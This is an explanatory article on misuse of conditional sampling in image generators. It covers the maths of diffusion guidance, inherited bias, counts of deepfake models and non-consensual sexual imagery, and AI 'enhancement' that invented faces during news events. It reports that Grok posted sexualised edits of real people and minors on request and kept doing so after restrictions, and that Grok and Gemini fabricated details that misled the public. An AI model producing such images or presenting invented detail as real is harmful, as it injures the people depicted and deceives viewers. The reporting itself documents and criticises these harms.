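# Misuse risks of conditional sampling in generative models: deepfakes, misinformation and inherited bias

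## How conditional sampling works and where the risk comes from

Conditional sampling means generating an output that meets a given constraint from a generative model. A generative model is a computer program that has learned the statistical patterns of a large collection of images, texts or recordings and can produce new items that resemble them. The constraint may be a sentence describing the wanted picture, a photograph with a part missing, or a blurred scan to be sharpened. People use the technique for photo editing, medical imaging and protein design, but also to make deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or recordings that appear to show a real person or event) and to spread misinformation, meaning false or misleading content, whether or not it is meant to deceive. A separate problem is that the model fills in whatever the constraint leaves open with patterns from its training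 data, including any imbalances, even when the user has no ill intent.

### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps. Training runs in the opposite direction. Campbell, Benton and colleagues (2022), in *A Continuous Time Framework for Discrete Denoising Models*, describe a process that corrupts each training example bit by bit until only noise remains, and a network that learns to reverse the corruption. For images the corruption has a simple form. If x₀ is a clean photograph and ε is random noise, the noisy version at stage t is

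xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. Developers show the network many such mixtures and train it to predict ε.

A good prediction of the noise, rescaled and with its sign flipped, estimates the score, ∇ log pₜ(x), which is the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its probability fastest. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from random noise and moves it repeatedly along the score, usually adding a little fresh noise at each step. The same prediction also gives, at each step, an estimate of the finished picture, x̂₀, which is the average of all the clean images that the current noise could still become. This average is blurry early on and almost matches the final image near the end.

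Nothing so far lets anyone choose the picture. The distribution of outputs that the model learned from its training data, before any constraint applies, is the prior. The constraint itself, y, is the condition. The distribution of outputs that remain plausible once the condition applies is the posterior, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

p(x | y) = p(y | x) · p(x) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Taking the gradient with respect to x then removes p(y), which does not depend on the image. What is left is the equation on which most of this field rests, given in this form by Denker, Didi and colleagues (2024), in *DEFT*:

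∇ log pₜ(x | y) = ∇ log pₜ(x) + ∇ log pₜ(y | x)

The first term on the right is the model's own score, which pulls the noisy image toward anything that resembles the training data, regardless of the condition. The second term, called guidance, pulls the image toward those that make the condition more probable. A sampler needs both terms. *Fast constrained sampling in pre-trained diffusion models* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2024) reports experiments in which an older method with a high guidance weight burned the outline of a target face into the picture and left visible artefacts. Many systems multiply the guidance term by a number w, called the guidance scale. Setting w = 1 gives plain conditional sampling, and higher values also change who and what appears.

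### What counts as a condition

Anything that can score how well an image matches y can serve as a condition. *Generative Visual Prompt* (Wu, Motamed and colleagues, 2022) reweights the image prior by a penalty, making low-penalty images more probable. It applies this method to several kinds of image generator besides diffusion models, with text, classifiers and head pose as conditions. A language model's prompt is a condition in the same sense.

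| Condition | What the guidance term rewards | What it leaves to the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | A high match between image and sentence, scored by a network such as CLIP that compares the two | Everything the sentence does not mention |
| Mask | Agreement with the pixels outside the hole | The contents of the hole |
| Reference photograph | Similarity in style, pose or facial layout | The features that the comparison ignores |
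| Blurred or shrunken measurement | Agreement after the candidate image goes through the same blurring or shrinking | The fine detail |

For a mask, a matrix A picks out the known pixels, and guidance reduces the squared difference between A·x̂₀ and those pixels in the original photograph. Swapping A for a matrix that shrinks the image lets the same program enlarge small pictures. In *BRIDGETWIST*, Li, Qu and Liu (2026) use one pretrained model of celebrity faces for text prompts, enlarging and deblurring, changing only the scoring function.

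### Three ways to obtain the guidance term

Guidance is difficult because the condition applies to the finished image, while the sampler works on a noisy one. Calculating the guidance term exactly requires averaging p(y | x₀) over every clean image that the current noisy image could become. Nobody can compute that average for a large model, and practical methods differ in how they avoid doing so.

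One approach approximates the term during sampling. Diffusion posterior sampling, a widely used method from 2023, replaces the average with the single guess x̂₀ and scores how well that guess fits the condition. It needs no training, but it is slow because each step requires a gradient through the entire network. It is also biased. Li and colleagues point out that scoring the average image is not the same as averaging the scores of the possible images, and that the gap is widest early in sampling, when many different images are still possible. Their sampler keeps a set of candidates, weights each by how well it fits the condition, and resamples in proportion to the weights. In a small problem with a known answer, its error kept shrinking as they added candidates, while the error of two methods that guided without reweighting levelled off at a higher value.

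Developers can instead train the condition into the model. The network then receives the prompt or the masked photograph as an input and learns the posterior score directly. Text-to-image systems work this way. The results are good, but the training is expensive, needs large numbers of matched examples, and has to be repeated for each new kind of condition. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion, a well-known text-to-image model, took 500,000 additional training steps. (Inpainting means regenerating a masked part of an image while keeping the rest.)

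*DEFT* falls between the two. Denker and colleagues leave the large base model unchanged and train a small second network to supply only the guidance term. This network is usually 4 to 9% of the base model's size, though an appendix gives a range of up to 17%.

The method is based on Doob's h-transform, a result about random processes. If an observer watches thousands of runs of a speck of dust drifting at random, and keeps only those in which it lands in a certain corner of the room, the kept runs look exactly like those of a speck with the original drift plus one extra push. The push points in the direction in which log h rises fastest, where h is the probability that the speck will end in the corner from its current position. In image generation, the speck is the noisy image and the corner is the set of pictures that satisfy the condition. Denker and colleagues extend the result to noisy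 conditions, which make some endings more likely without ruling the others out. The extra push is then the guidance term in Bayes' rule.

To train the small add-on network, a clean image is masked or blurred to obtain y. Noise is then added to the clean image, and the frozen model predicts that noise. The small network is adjusted until its output plus the frozen prediction matches the true noise, so it learns the part of the noise prediction that depends on y. It also receives the current estimate x̂₀ and a rough version of the guidance direction, so it can start from an easily computed approximation and correct it.

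### Where the two risks enter

Without a condition, a diffusion model produces some plausible picture, and the chance that it shows a particular politician in a particular place is negligible. The guidance term steers the picture toward a condition y that the user chooses, while the model's own score keeps it looking like a photograph, so a forger gets both specific content and realism. No term in the equation depends on whether y describes something real, so a prompt for an event that never happened works as well as any other. However, a model that saw few or no pictures of a private individual cannot depict that person from a name alone, so the forger has to supply the likeness through a photograph or further training.

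The risk of bias comes from the other term. Li and colleagues include a toy problem that happens to show the effect exactly. Their prior is a cloud of points with two clusters, one holding 75% of the probability and the other 25%. Their condition is a noisy observation halfway between the clusters, which fits both equally well. The correct posterior draws both clusters toward the midpoint and still divides them 75 to 25. The general rule, for any two groups A and B that might appear in an image, is

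P(A | y) / P(B | y) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [p(y | A) / p(y | B)]

When a prompt fits both groups equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the outputs keep the prior's odds. That prior can be skewed. Wu and colleagues report that StyleGAN2, an older face generator, is more likely to produce white faces. They also found that the last ratio is often not 1 when one might expect it to be. The guidance term in their work comes from CLIP, a learned model with its own skew, and the phrase "without makeup" shifted the generated faces toward women.

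A more accurate sampler does not help with any of this. Li and colleagues prove that their method approaches the posterior of the learned prior as the number of candidates grows. That posterior inherits any skew in the prior. A trained add-on may introduce a second source of bias. Denker and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on a small dataset risks overfitting to its biases.

### How method papers describe the risk

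Researchers who develop sampling methods have known about misinformation and bias for years, but they disagree about how far their own methods are responsible. Campbell and colleagues wrote in 2022 that generative models can spread misinformation by reducing the resources needed to make realistic fake content, and that people who take the samples for objective truth may perpetuate discrimination against minorities. Denker and colleagues state that deepfakes, misinformation and inherited bias are risks of other conditional sampling methods as well as their own. This statement appears in a checklist at the back of their paper, while the conclusion mentions only bias. Graikos and colleagues write that existing models can already alter images, but that the more precise control their method offers could make fabrications more convincing.

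By contrast, Li and colleagues argued in October 2026 that their sampler inherits the impacts of conditional generation in general "without introducing new specific risks", and they marked the question on broader impacts as not applicable.

In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and two studies examined what they wrote. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) found that they usually discussed privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. The longest statement accompanied the paper on the language model GPT-3, and some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the ethical analysis. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) records statements that denied any foreseeable consequence in wording close to the conference's own instructions. It also quotes authors who wrote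 that their method improved existing capabilities without adding a radically new one. Li and colleagues took nearly the same position six years later.

The conference's current guideline gives that position less support than it may seem to. Under it, authors should point out any direct path to a harmful application. For example, someone who improves the quality of a generative model can reasonably be expected to mention deepfakes, but someone who devises a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not, even though faster training also helps people who make deepfakes. A conditional sampler serves many tasks, but its whole function is to make a generative model produce specified content, and *BRIDGETWIST* demonstrates this on faces described in words. That looks much closer to the first example. The guideline also defines "not applicable" as meaning that the work has no societal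 impact, whereas Li and colleagues explain that the impact is inherited. Their explanation is defensible, but it does not match the box they ticked.

*DEFT* and *BRIDGETWIST* also answer "not applicable" on safeguards, on the grounds that they release no high-risk model. In practice, this leaves safeguards to whoever publishes the base model.

### Whether a general-purpose sampler changes the risk

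Inherited risk could still grow if a new sampler reduced the computing needed for fabrication or removed the need for training. As a rough check, timings published by Graikos and colleagues show that their sampler made one kind of editing much faster than its predecessors did. They tested several methods on filling a box that covered a quarter of an image. Theirs took 15 seconds with no training. Two older training-free methods took 6 and 8 minutes, and a third took about a minute with worse results. Memory use also fell, from roughly 17 to 9 gigabytes, so more modest graphics cards can handle the task.

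For an edit as common as filling a hole in an image, a forger already has a purpose-trained tool, so the new method should be compared with that tool rather than with those predecessors. The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion did the same job in 4 seconds and did it better, scoring 32.9 on a standard measure of distance from real images, against 42.0 for the new method (lower is better). It took 500,000 extra training steps, but the developers ran these once and users do not have to repeat them.

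The add-on in *DEFT* fills in a missing part of an image in about 4.4 seconds, compared with 101 for diffusion posterior sampling, but it first needs 3.9 hours of training. At those speeds, the training saves time overall only after about 150 images, so it mainly helps people producing images in bulk. More strikingly, an add-on trained on just 10 images produced more realistic fillings than three of the four training-free methods in the comparison. However, the test used everyday photographs with random patches missing, so it doesn't show that 10 images are enough to learn a stranger's face.

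*DEFT* also avoids taking gradients through the large model, and presents this as an advantage when the model is available only through a company's interface. This probably doesn't weaken the protection a company gets from keeping its model private as much as one might fear, because the method still needs the model's noise prediction at every step, and an ordinary image service returns only a finished picture.

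*BRIDGETWIST* needs no task-specific training, but it requires more computation. In a test on tiny images of ten kinds of object, a run with 64 candidates took 102,528 passes through the network and produced the requested category 98% of the time. A run with 4 candidates took 6,408 passes and succeeded 63% of the time, while a simpler method reached 78% with the same amount of computation. The sampler also works only with Schrödinger bridges, a less common family of models that Li and colleagues say takes more work to prepare than using an existing diffusion model. Judged by these requirements alone, their claim that the method poses no new specific risk holds up.

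A general sampler accepts any condition that someone can write as a score, including conditions that the developers of a purpose-trained model did not anticipate. Graikos and colleagues applied an off-the-shelf program that labels the parts of a face to 100 reference portraits, then steered Stable Diffusion to reproduce each layout without any additional training. Overlap with the reference rose from 0.09 without guidance to 0.42 with it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers concede that the faces may fall short of what a specialised face model would produce. None of the sampling papers tested whether such images deceive anyone, so it remains a reasonable guess that finer control makes fabrications more convincing.

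## Fabricated images of real people

A fake sexual image of a real person can harm that person even if every viewer knows it is fake, whereas political forgeries and financial scams work only if someone believes them. This probably helps explain why sexual material has dominated deepfakes from early on. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2019 report by Ajder and colleagues in which 96% of deepfake content online was pornographic. It also cites a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, which found that 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic and that 99% of the victims were women. Researchers call this material non-consensual intimate imagery, a term for sexual or intimate images made or shared without the consent of the person shown.

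### Three ways to supply a likeness

A name in a prompt may be enough to depict a film star, but a forger depicting a private person has to supply the likeness, usually by editing part of a photograph, animating one or personalising a model.

Editing needs one ordinary picture. It is a form of inpainting, in which the sampler fills in a marked region and keeps the rest, including the face, the room and the light. Whatever replaces the clothing is a guess based on other people's bodies and contains no information about the person in the picture. The result looks like that person because most of it is a real photograph of them. Many newer editors accept a written instruction instead of a marked region.

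Personalisation means fine-tuning a model on a few pictures so that it can depict a particular person or object. The likeness goes into the model itself, and a word in the prompt then calls it up. Most people do this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's large grids of numbers, the adapted model uses

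W + B · A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 and an inner width of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The correction fits in a small file. Once its maker shares that file, anyone who has the base model can generate any number of new pictures of the person, in scenes that no photograph ever showed, without owning a single picture of them.

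Personalised models need few source pictures. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found popular models made with around 200 pictures, but the makers of many others reported using as few as 20. They also cite a tutorial advertised as giving results in 15 minutes on a good home computer. That figure is an advertising claim, but the number of models in circulation suggests that the process is not difficult.

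An image-to-video model needs only one photograph to animate a person. It takes the photograph as a reference frame, along with a sentence describing what should happen, and generates a short clip. The photograph determines who appears, and the model generates the movement using patterns it learned from other videos.

The face-swap programs that spread from 2017 required much more. They generally had to learn a face from many pictures and then paste it, frame by frame, over someone else's face in an existing video. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, write that these tools took substantial technical expertise, so few people could use them, and that the main targets were famous women.

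Large pretrained models changed this because they have already learned what faces, skin and lighting generally look like, so the forger's pictures only have to add what is particular to one person. Editing and animation require no further training, since the photograph acts as the condition during sampling. Commercial websites have since made it possible to do this by uploading a picture and clicking a button. Earlier research that Cui and colleagues cite found prices as low as six cents an image.

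### Counting models made to depict one person

Personalised models are easier to count than the images they produce, because people upload the models to public sites. Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every model labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share variants of image generators. By December 2024 there were 34,439 of these models, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. An initial check showed that almost all of them were intended for making photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Four in five were labelled LoRA. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images.

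Their finding that 96% of deepfake models target women comes from a separate and much smaller set. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face, another large model repository, for variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, an image generator released in August 2024. They removed rarely used models and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349. They judged 2,083 of these to be deepfake models, of which 2,008 depicted women. (The rows in their table add up to 2,081 and 2,006, which gives the same percentage.) Most models in the larger set had no gender label, but 6,883 were labelled "female" and only 99 "male". Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women.

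It is harder to say how many of these models people use for sexual images. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the label "sexy" and 0.2% the label "nude", but Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to omit such labels. Some also disguise their file names, and *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* describes converting scrambled names back into ordinary letters before analysing them. Download counts are also an unreliable measure of use, since one downloaded file may produce thousands of pictures or none.

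Requests show a similar imbalance between women and men. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examines Civitai's bounties, in which users offer a reward for a model or image they want. Of 321 requests for deepfakes, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person. The study classes only 24 of these requests as explicit. Much of the demand may be for harmless pictures, but requesters need not say how they plan to use a likeness.

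Supply was still growing quickly when Hawkins and colleagues' count ended. Uploaders added almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024, after a jump in August that coincided with the release of Flux. That December, 44% of new Flux adaptations on Civitai depicted identifiable people. A few uploaders accounted for much of the total. One account had posted 975 models, while half of the 2,804 accounts had posted just one. The "Celebrity" label was broad and included a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

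### Private people as targets

A search for models that depict celebrities will mostly find celebrities, so it cannot measure how often people target someone they know. Cui and colleagues studied a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users request images of people they choose. A requester typically posts an ordinary photograph and asks for a sexual version, which another user may then produce.

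From 27 January to 8 March 2026, the researchers collected 80,366 posts containing 49,874 media files. They identified 24,105 of the files as AI-made sexual images or videos of real people, and 34% of these were videos. Overall, 55.8% of the items depicted people who were not celebrities.

| | Celebrities | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Share of videos | 39.7% | 60.3% |
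| Share of requests | 25.2% | 74.8% |
| Requests with a matching response | 25.2% | 21.7% |

Software did most of the sorting, and some of it had little testing. One program selected the explicit images, and a commercial detector picked out those that AI had generated. The detector tends to miss photographs in which only the clothing has changed, so the researchers trained another program to find these. They trained it on 164 pictures and tested it on 42 more. It made no errors in recognising the edited ones, but 42 pictures are too few to show how often it fails across thousands. The researchers also checked 200 videos by hand, found that more than 98% were AI-made sexual content, and then included all 8,203 videos in their count. None of these steps tests whether the person in an image exists, so the total may include some invented people, though probably few, because the board is devoted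 to requests.

The split between celebrities and others is approximate. Cui and colleagues counted all widely known public figures as celebrities, including influencers with more than 10,000 followers. They used Google's Gemini model to name the person in each picture, then used a second run to check the answer. The results matched human labels on 88 of 100 test images. If all the errors ran in the same direction, the true share of non-celebrities could be anywhere from about 44% to 68%. The model was instructed to name a celebrity only when very confident, so minor public figures may often have been counted as ordinary people. Even at 44%, private individuals would make up a large part of the targets.

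Cui and colleagues contrast their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier work and describe a significant shift towards people in users' own social circles. The comparison is weak because they give the 4.7% only in their abstract, without naming its source, and because earlier researchers had looked in places that favoured famous targets. MrDeepFakes, a marketplace for sexual deepfakes that closed in May 2025, allowed only celebrities. A board where anyone can post a photograph of anyone would probably have shown more private targets in any year. The study shows that private people are now common targets, but it can't show how fast their share has grown.

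The tools used provide better evidence of a real change. SDXL, a member of the Stable Diffusion family, accounts for 36.4% of the wholly generated celebrity images but only 18.2% of those showing other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the gap to the many ready-made models of celebrities. Users of the board had shared links to 864 explicit models that each depicted one person, and 98.6% of these showed famous women. Few such models exist for private people. In video, where a single photograph is enough, the leading tool accounts for about the same share of both groups, and private people make up a larger share of the targets than in still images. We would expect this pattern if single-photograph methods had widened the pool of victims.

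Most of this material comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The Stable Diffusion family produced 42.4% of the wholly generated images (the abstract gives 42.7%) and Flux another 15.3%. Wan, an open-weight video generator, produced 66.5% of the videos. These shares are based on the commercial detector's estimate of the source of each file. They exclude photographs in which only the clothing was changed, because the detector cannot reliably identify the model used. The sample also excludes commercial undressing sites and private groups, so open-weight models may be less dominant in the abuse as a whole than on this board.

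Cui and colleagues found that 61 regular producers who posted under a name accounted for about a fifth of all items, and the busiest posted 780. Some producers asked requesters for the target's name and their own relationship to her, which ties the fabricated image to an identifiable person. Only 22.6% of requests received a matching response, but the true rate is likely higher because the face-matching software misses unclear faces.

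### The Grok case

Users of open-weight models need suitable hardware and some patience. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, required neither. Truthdig's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* dates the launch of its photo-editing feature to 29 December 2025. Grok has an account on X, Musk's social network, and users could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly. By 6 January, governments around the world were protesting, as Chan (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*.

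The best-known measure of the scale comes from a nonprofit research group. Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) puts the total at 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Nobody counted 3 million images. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made between 29 December and 8 January, and sorted the sample with the help of AI. According to figures that The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces, 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, so the estimate is

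12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

A sample of that size estimates the total to within about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is proportionally much less precise because it scales up only 101 sampled images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, which treats the middle of the range as its lower end.

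Judging what counts as sexualised is probably a larger source of error than sampling. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reports a separate analysis of 4.4 million images posted over nine days, which conservatively classed 41% of them, or 1.8 million, as sexualised images of women. The Center's share was 65%, but it covered men, women and children over a slightly longer period. Neither total counts only real people whom Grok undressed without their consent, since a sexualised image may also show an invented person or someone who requested the image. Both analyses still put the number of sexualised images in the millions within two weeks. The 4chan board, by comparison, yielded 24,105 items in 41 days.

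X restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January it limited image editing to paying users, but Futurism noted that those users could still undress people. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) adds that non-subscribers could still edit images. On 14 January X announced a stricter rule. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's account on X would no longer let any user, paying or not, alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. However, Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app apparently still "digitally undresses" people in photographs.

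Reports of continuing abuse followed for months. On 12 June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-made content still on the platform. Two days later, *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported new research in which users could still make fake nudes. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026). (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.) The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also recounts findings by Reuters that Grok produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. These reports show that the January restrictions did not end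 the abuse, but none measures how much remained, so the restrictions may have reduced it considerably.

No regulator has yet reached a final decision in the two main European inquiries. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) welcomed the new restrictions but kept the case open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, narrows the case to X's duties on illegal content, which include intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom set aside questions about children's access to pornography after X changed its age checks. It has issued no provisional finding and plans another update before the end of the year.

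The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced under EU law and found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed Grok, because the legal and technical links between them made the chatbot either part of X or a related system. X might argue that Grok is a separate service.

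In the United States, the main disputes are in court, over whether the person who requested an image or the company that carried out the request is responsible for it. xAI held the user responsible in July, when it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). Virginia and Oregon hold the company responsible, and on 23 November they sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against the company. Both states allege that it misled consumers about its safeguards. Oregon adds that the company broke trade practices law simply by making Grok available without strong enough protections, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image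 generation* (Popular AI, 2026).

People whose pictures Grok altered have also sued. In a proposed class action in California, a federal judge ruled that the women suing could keep their names private, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports. The court also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* covers another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI reuses abusive outputs as training data. If this is true, training on those outputs would shift the model's prior towards producing more like them.

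Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes an 18 November complaint by Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of MuslimGirl.com. She alleges that Grok posted sexualised images of her, some showing her without her hijab, beneath a photograph she had shared. She says that after she reported the images, X hid them from her but not from other users. No court has yet ruled on whether her allegations or those of the states are true.

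### Fraud with a public figure's face and voice

Fraud depends on viewers believing the fabrication. Famous people are still the most useful people to impersonate, because viewers already recognise and may trust them, and hours of their speech are freely available. The method is again conditional sampling, applied to sound as well as pictures. A speech generator is conditioned on a recording of the person and produces speech from a new script in that voice, while a video model matches the lip movements to the words.

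A typical use of fabricated images of real people is in false investment advertisements. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) described how scammers use AI-made or manipulated content to impersonate public figures on Facebook and Instagram. The advertisements falsely suggest that these people profited from an investment. Anyone who clicks typically reaches a fraudulent page that may ask for payment details.

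The Commission found that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the European Union. Those totals include scams without deepfakes. An impression is one display of an advertisement, so the figures measure exposure, not the number of victims or the money lost.

Unlike X with Grok, Meta had identified the risk in its annual reports. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta assessed the risk poorly and did too little about it, for example by failing to detect fake accounts that posted scam advertisements in bulk. Meta can still contest these findings. Most of the remedies the Commission suggests, such as verifying who pays for an advertisement and sharing warnings with banks, would work whether or not the face in the advertisement is fake.

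## Enhanced photographs that invent the missing detail

A picture can misrepresent a real person even when nobody means to deceive. Someone who asks an AI tool to sharpen a blurred face or remove a mask from it usually wants to know what the person looks like. The tool returns a clear photograph, but it bases much of the detail on pictures of other people.

### Why the tool has to guess

Sharpening and unmasking are both forms of conditional sampling, with the blurred or masked picture as the condition y. Nobody can reliably recover the original from y, because blurring, shrinking and masking all discard information. If a program shrinks a photograph by a factor of 32 in each direction, each remaining pixel is roughly the average of a block of 1,024 original pixels, so a vast number of different faces shrink to the same small picture. The pixels beneath a mask contribute nothing to y, so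 the only clues to the mouth and chin are the mask's outline and the rest of the face.

The model returns one of the faces that fit the blurred photo, and its prior determines which of them are likely. Ordinary enlargement software also computes new pixels, as Resch explains in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, but it applies a fixed formula to the recorded ones, so a blurred face stays blurred.

A sharp guess also tends to be further from the truth than a blurred one. Suppose the faces that fit y scatter around their average with variance V. A program that returns the average has an expected squared error of V. A program that instead draws one face at random from the posterior has an expected squared error of V + V = 2V, because the true face and the drawn face vary independently around that average. Resch describes a 2024 study with a related proof that uncertainty about the true scene grows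 as restored images look more realistic, and that perfect realism requires at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

A comment published by Hackaday (2020) points out that people looking at a blurred face know they have limited data, but a sharp picture removes that doubt.

Invented detail can appear even when nobody has asked for an enhancement. *Polished pixels* tested six AI methods for compressing image files and found that strong compression could alter the colours or shapes of tattoos.

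### Faces and objects invented during breaking news

On 7 January 2026, a US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. In bystander video, a mask covered the lower half of the agent's face throughout. Users of X asked Grok to remove the mask, and it generated images of an unmasked face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions, including one in which the man was smiling.

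Some people disclosed where the face came from. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, quotes a user who wrote that Grok had removed the mask. Another user presented the face as the agent's and asked whether anyone had seen him.

The name Steve Grove soon circulated with the picture, and people turned their anger on at least two unrelated men, according to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. One, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Missouri. Misbar (2026) reports threats against him and his family, and Tuquero adds that Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal. The other is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. News organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross, whose face did not match the invented one, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti's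 killing is the latest altered photo* (2026).

It is less certain how the name became attached to the face. Cooper and Farid (2026) write in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Identification* that a reverse image search on the unmasked picture led to the publisher. However, NPR, whose report they cite, wrote that the origin of the name was not immediately clear, and Tuquero notes that it was the gun-shop owner who resembled the picture. The invented face may have led people to the name, or only made an existing rumour more believable.

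On 24 January, federal agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse. Within days, an AI-enhanced version of a blurred frame from a video of the shooting spread online. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) compares it with the original video. In the enhanced image, one agent is missing his head and hands, and the bottom of a man's boot looks something like a jagged rock.

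A less obvious change was more damaging. Video shows that Pretti was holding a phone, but in the enhanced picture the object looked like a handgun. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) reports that people shared the picture as a real photograph of him with a weapon, and uses a hidden watermark to trace the editing to Google's Gemini. Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. His office told AFP that staff had not realised it "had been slightly edited" (*'Misrepresent reality'*, 2026).

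An invented face can also cast doubt on an arrest. After a gunman killed the political activist Charlie Kirk in Utah on 10 September 2025, the FBI released security-camera images of a "person of interest", and X users asked Grok to enhance them. PolitiFact's *Image altered by AI led to false claims about shooter* reports that Utah's Washington County Sheriff's Office shared one of the results, still bearing a Grok watermark, and called it much clearer than other images in the media. The office later edited the post to say that the image appeared to be AI-enhanced. When the authorities released a mugshot of the man they had arrested, social media users noticed that his nose and chin differed from those in altered images and suggested that he was the wrong man. Grok had also replaced the flag design on the suspect's shirt with random shapes.

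### How often a restored face matches the right person

The Minneapolis case prompted Cooper and Farid to measure how well commercial tools reconstruct a hidden face. They started with photographs of 400 people, removed the lower half of each face, and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to fill in the missing half. They also tested Grok on 80 of the faces. A face-recognition program scored how similar each result was to the original, on a scale from −1 to 1.

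| Pictures compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two real photographs of the same person | 0.71 |
| Original and Gemini's reconstruction | 0.52 |
| Original and Grok's reconstruction | 0.51 |
| Original and ChatGPT's reconstruction | 0.34 |
| Two different people of the same gender and race | 0.04 |

The reconstructions resemble the right person much more closely than a stranger would, as expected when the tool works from the real eyes and forehead. They also share the original's pose and lighting, which may inflate the scores. The researchers therefore ran a second test on news photographs of 91 US senators wearing real masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The average scores were 0.41 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. When they asked ChatGPT to unmask the same senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

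An investigator has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. At a threshold that allows one false match in 100 comparisons, the software failed to match only 6 to 8% of the unmasked senators to their portraits. But searching a database of a million strangers at that threshold would return about 10,000 wrong people. At one false match in a million, the search would return about one wrong person, but the software missed 45 to 52% of the senators. It missed almost nobody when it compared two real photographs. The strictest thresholds are extrapolated from a fitted bell curve, so these percentages are approximate. Senators may also be an easy test, because the models have probably seen many pictures of them.

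Similarity was lower for women than for men with both ChatGPT and Gemini. It also varied by race, but differently for each model. With ChatGPT it was highest for South Asian faces, and with Gemini it was lowest for East Asian faces. Cooper and Farid leave open whether the cause is the training data or a difference in how much the upper half of a face reveals.

Image models released since this test may produce a more convincing chin, but they still have no information about the real one.

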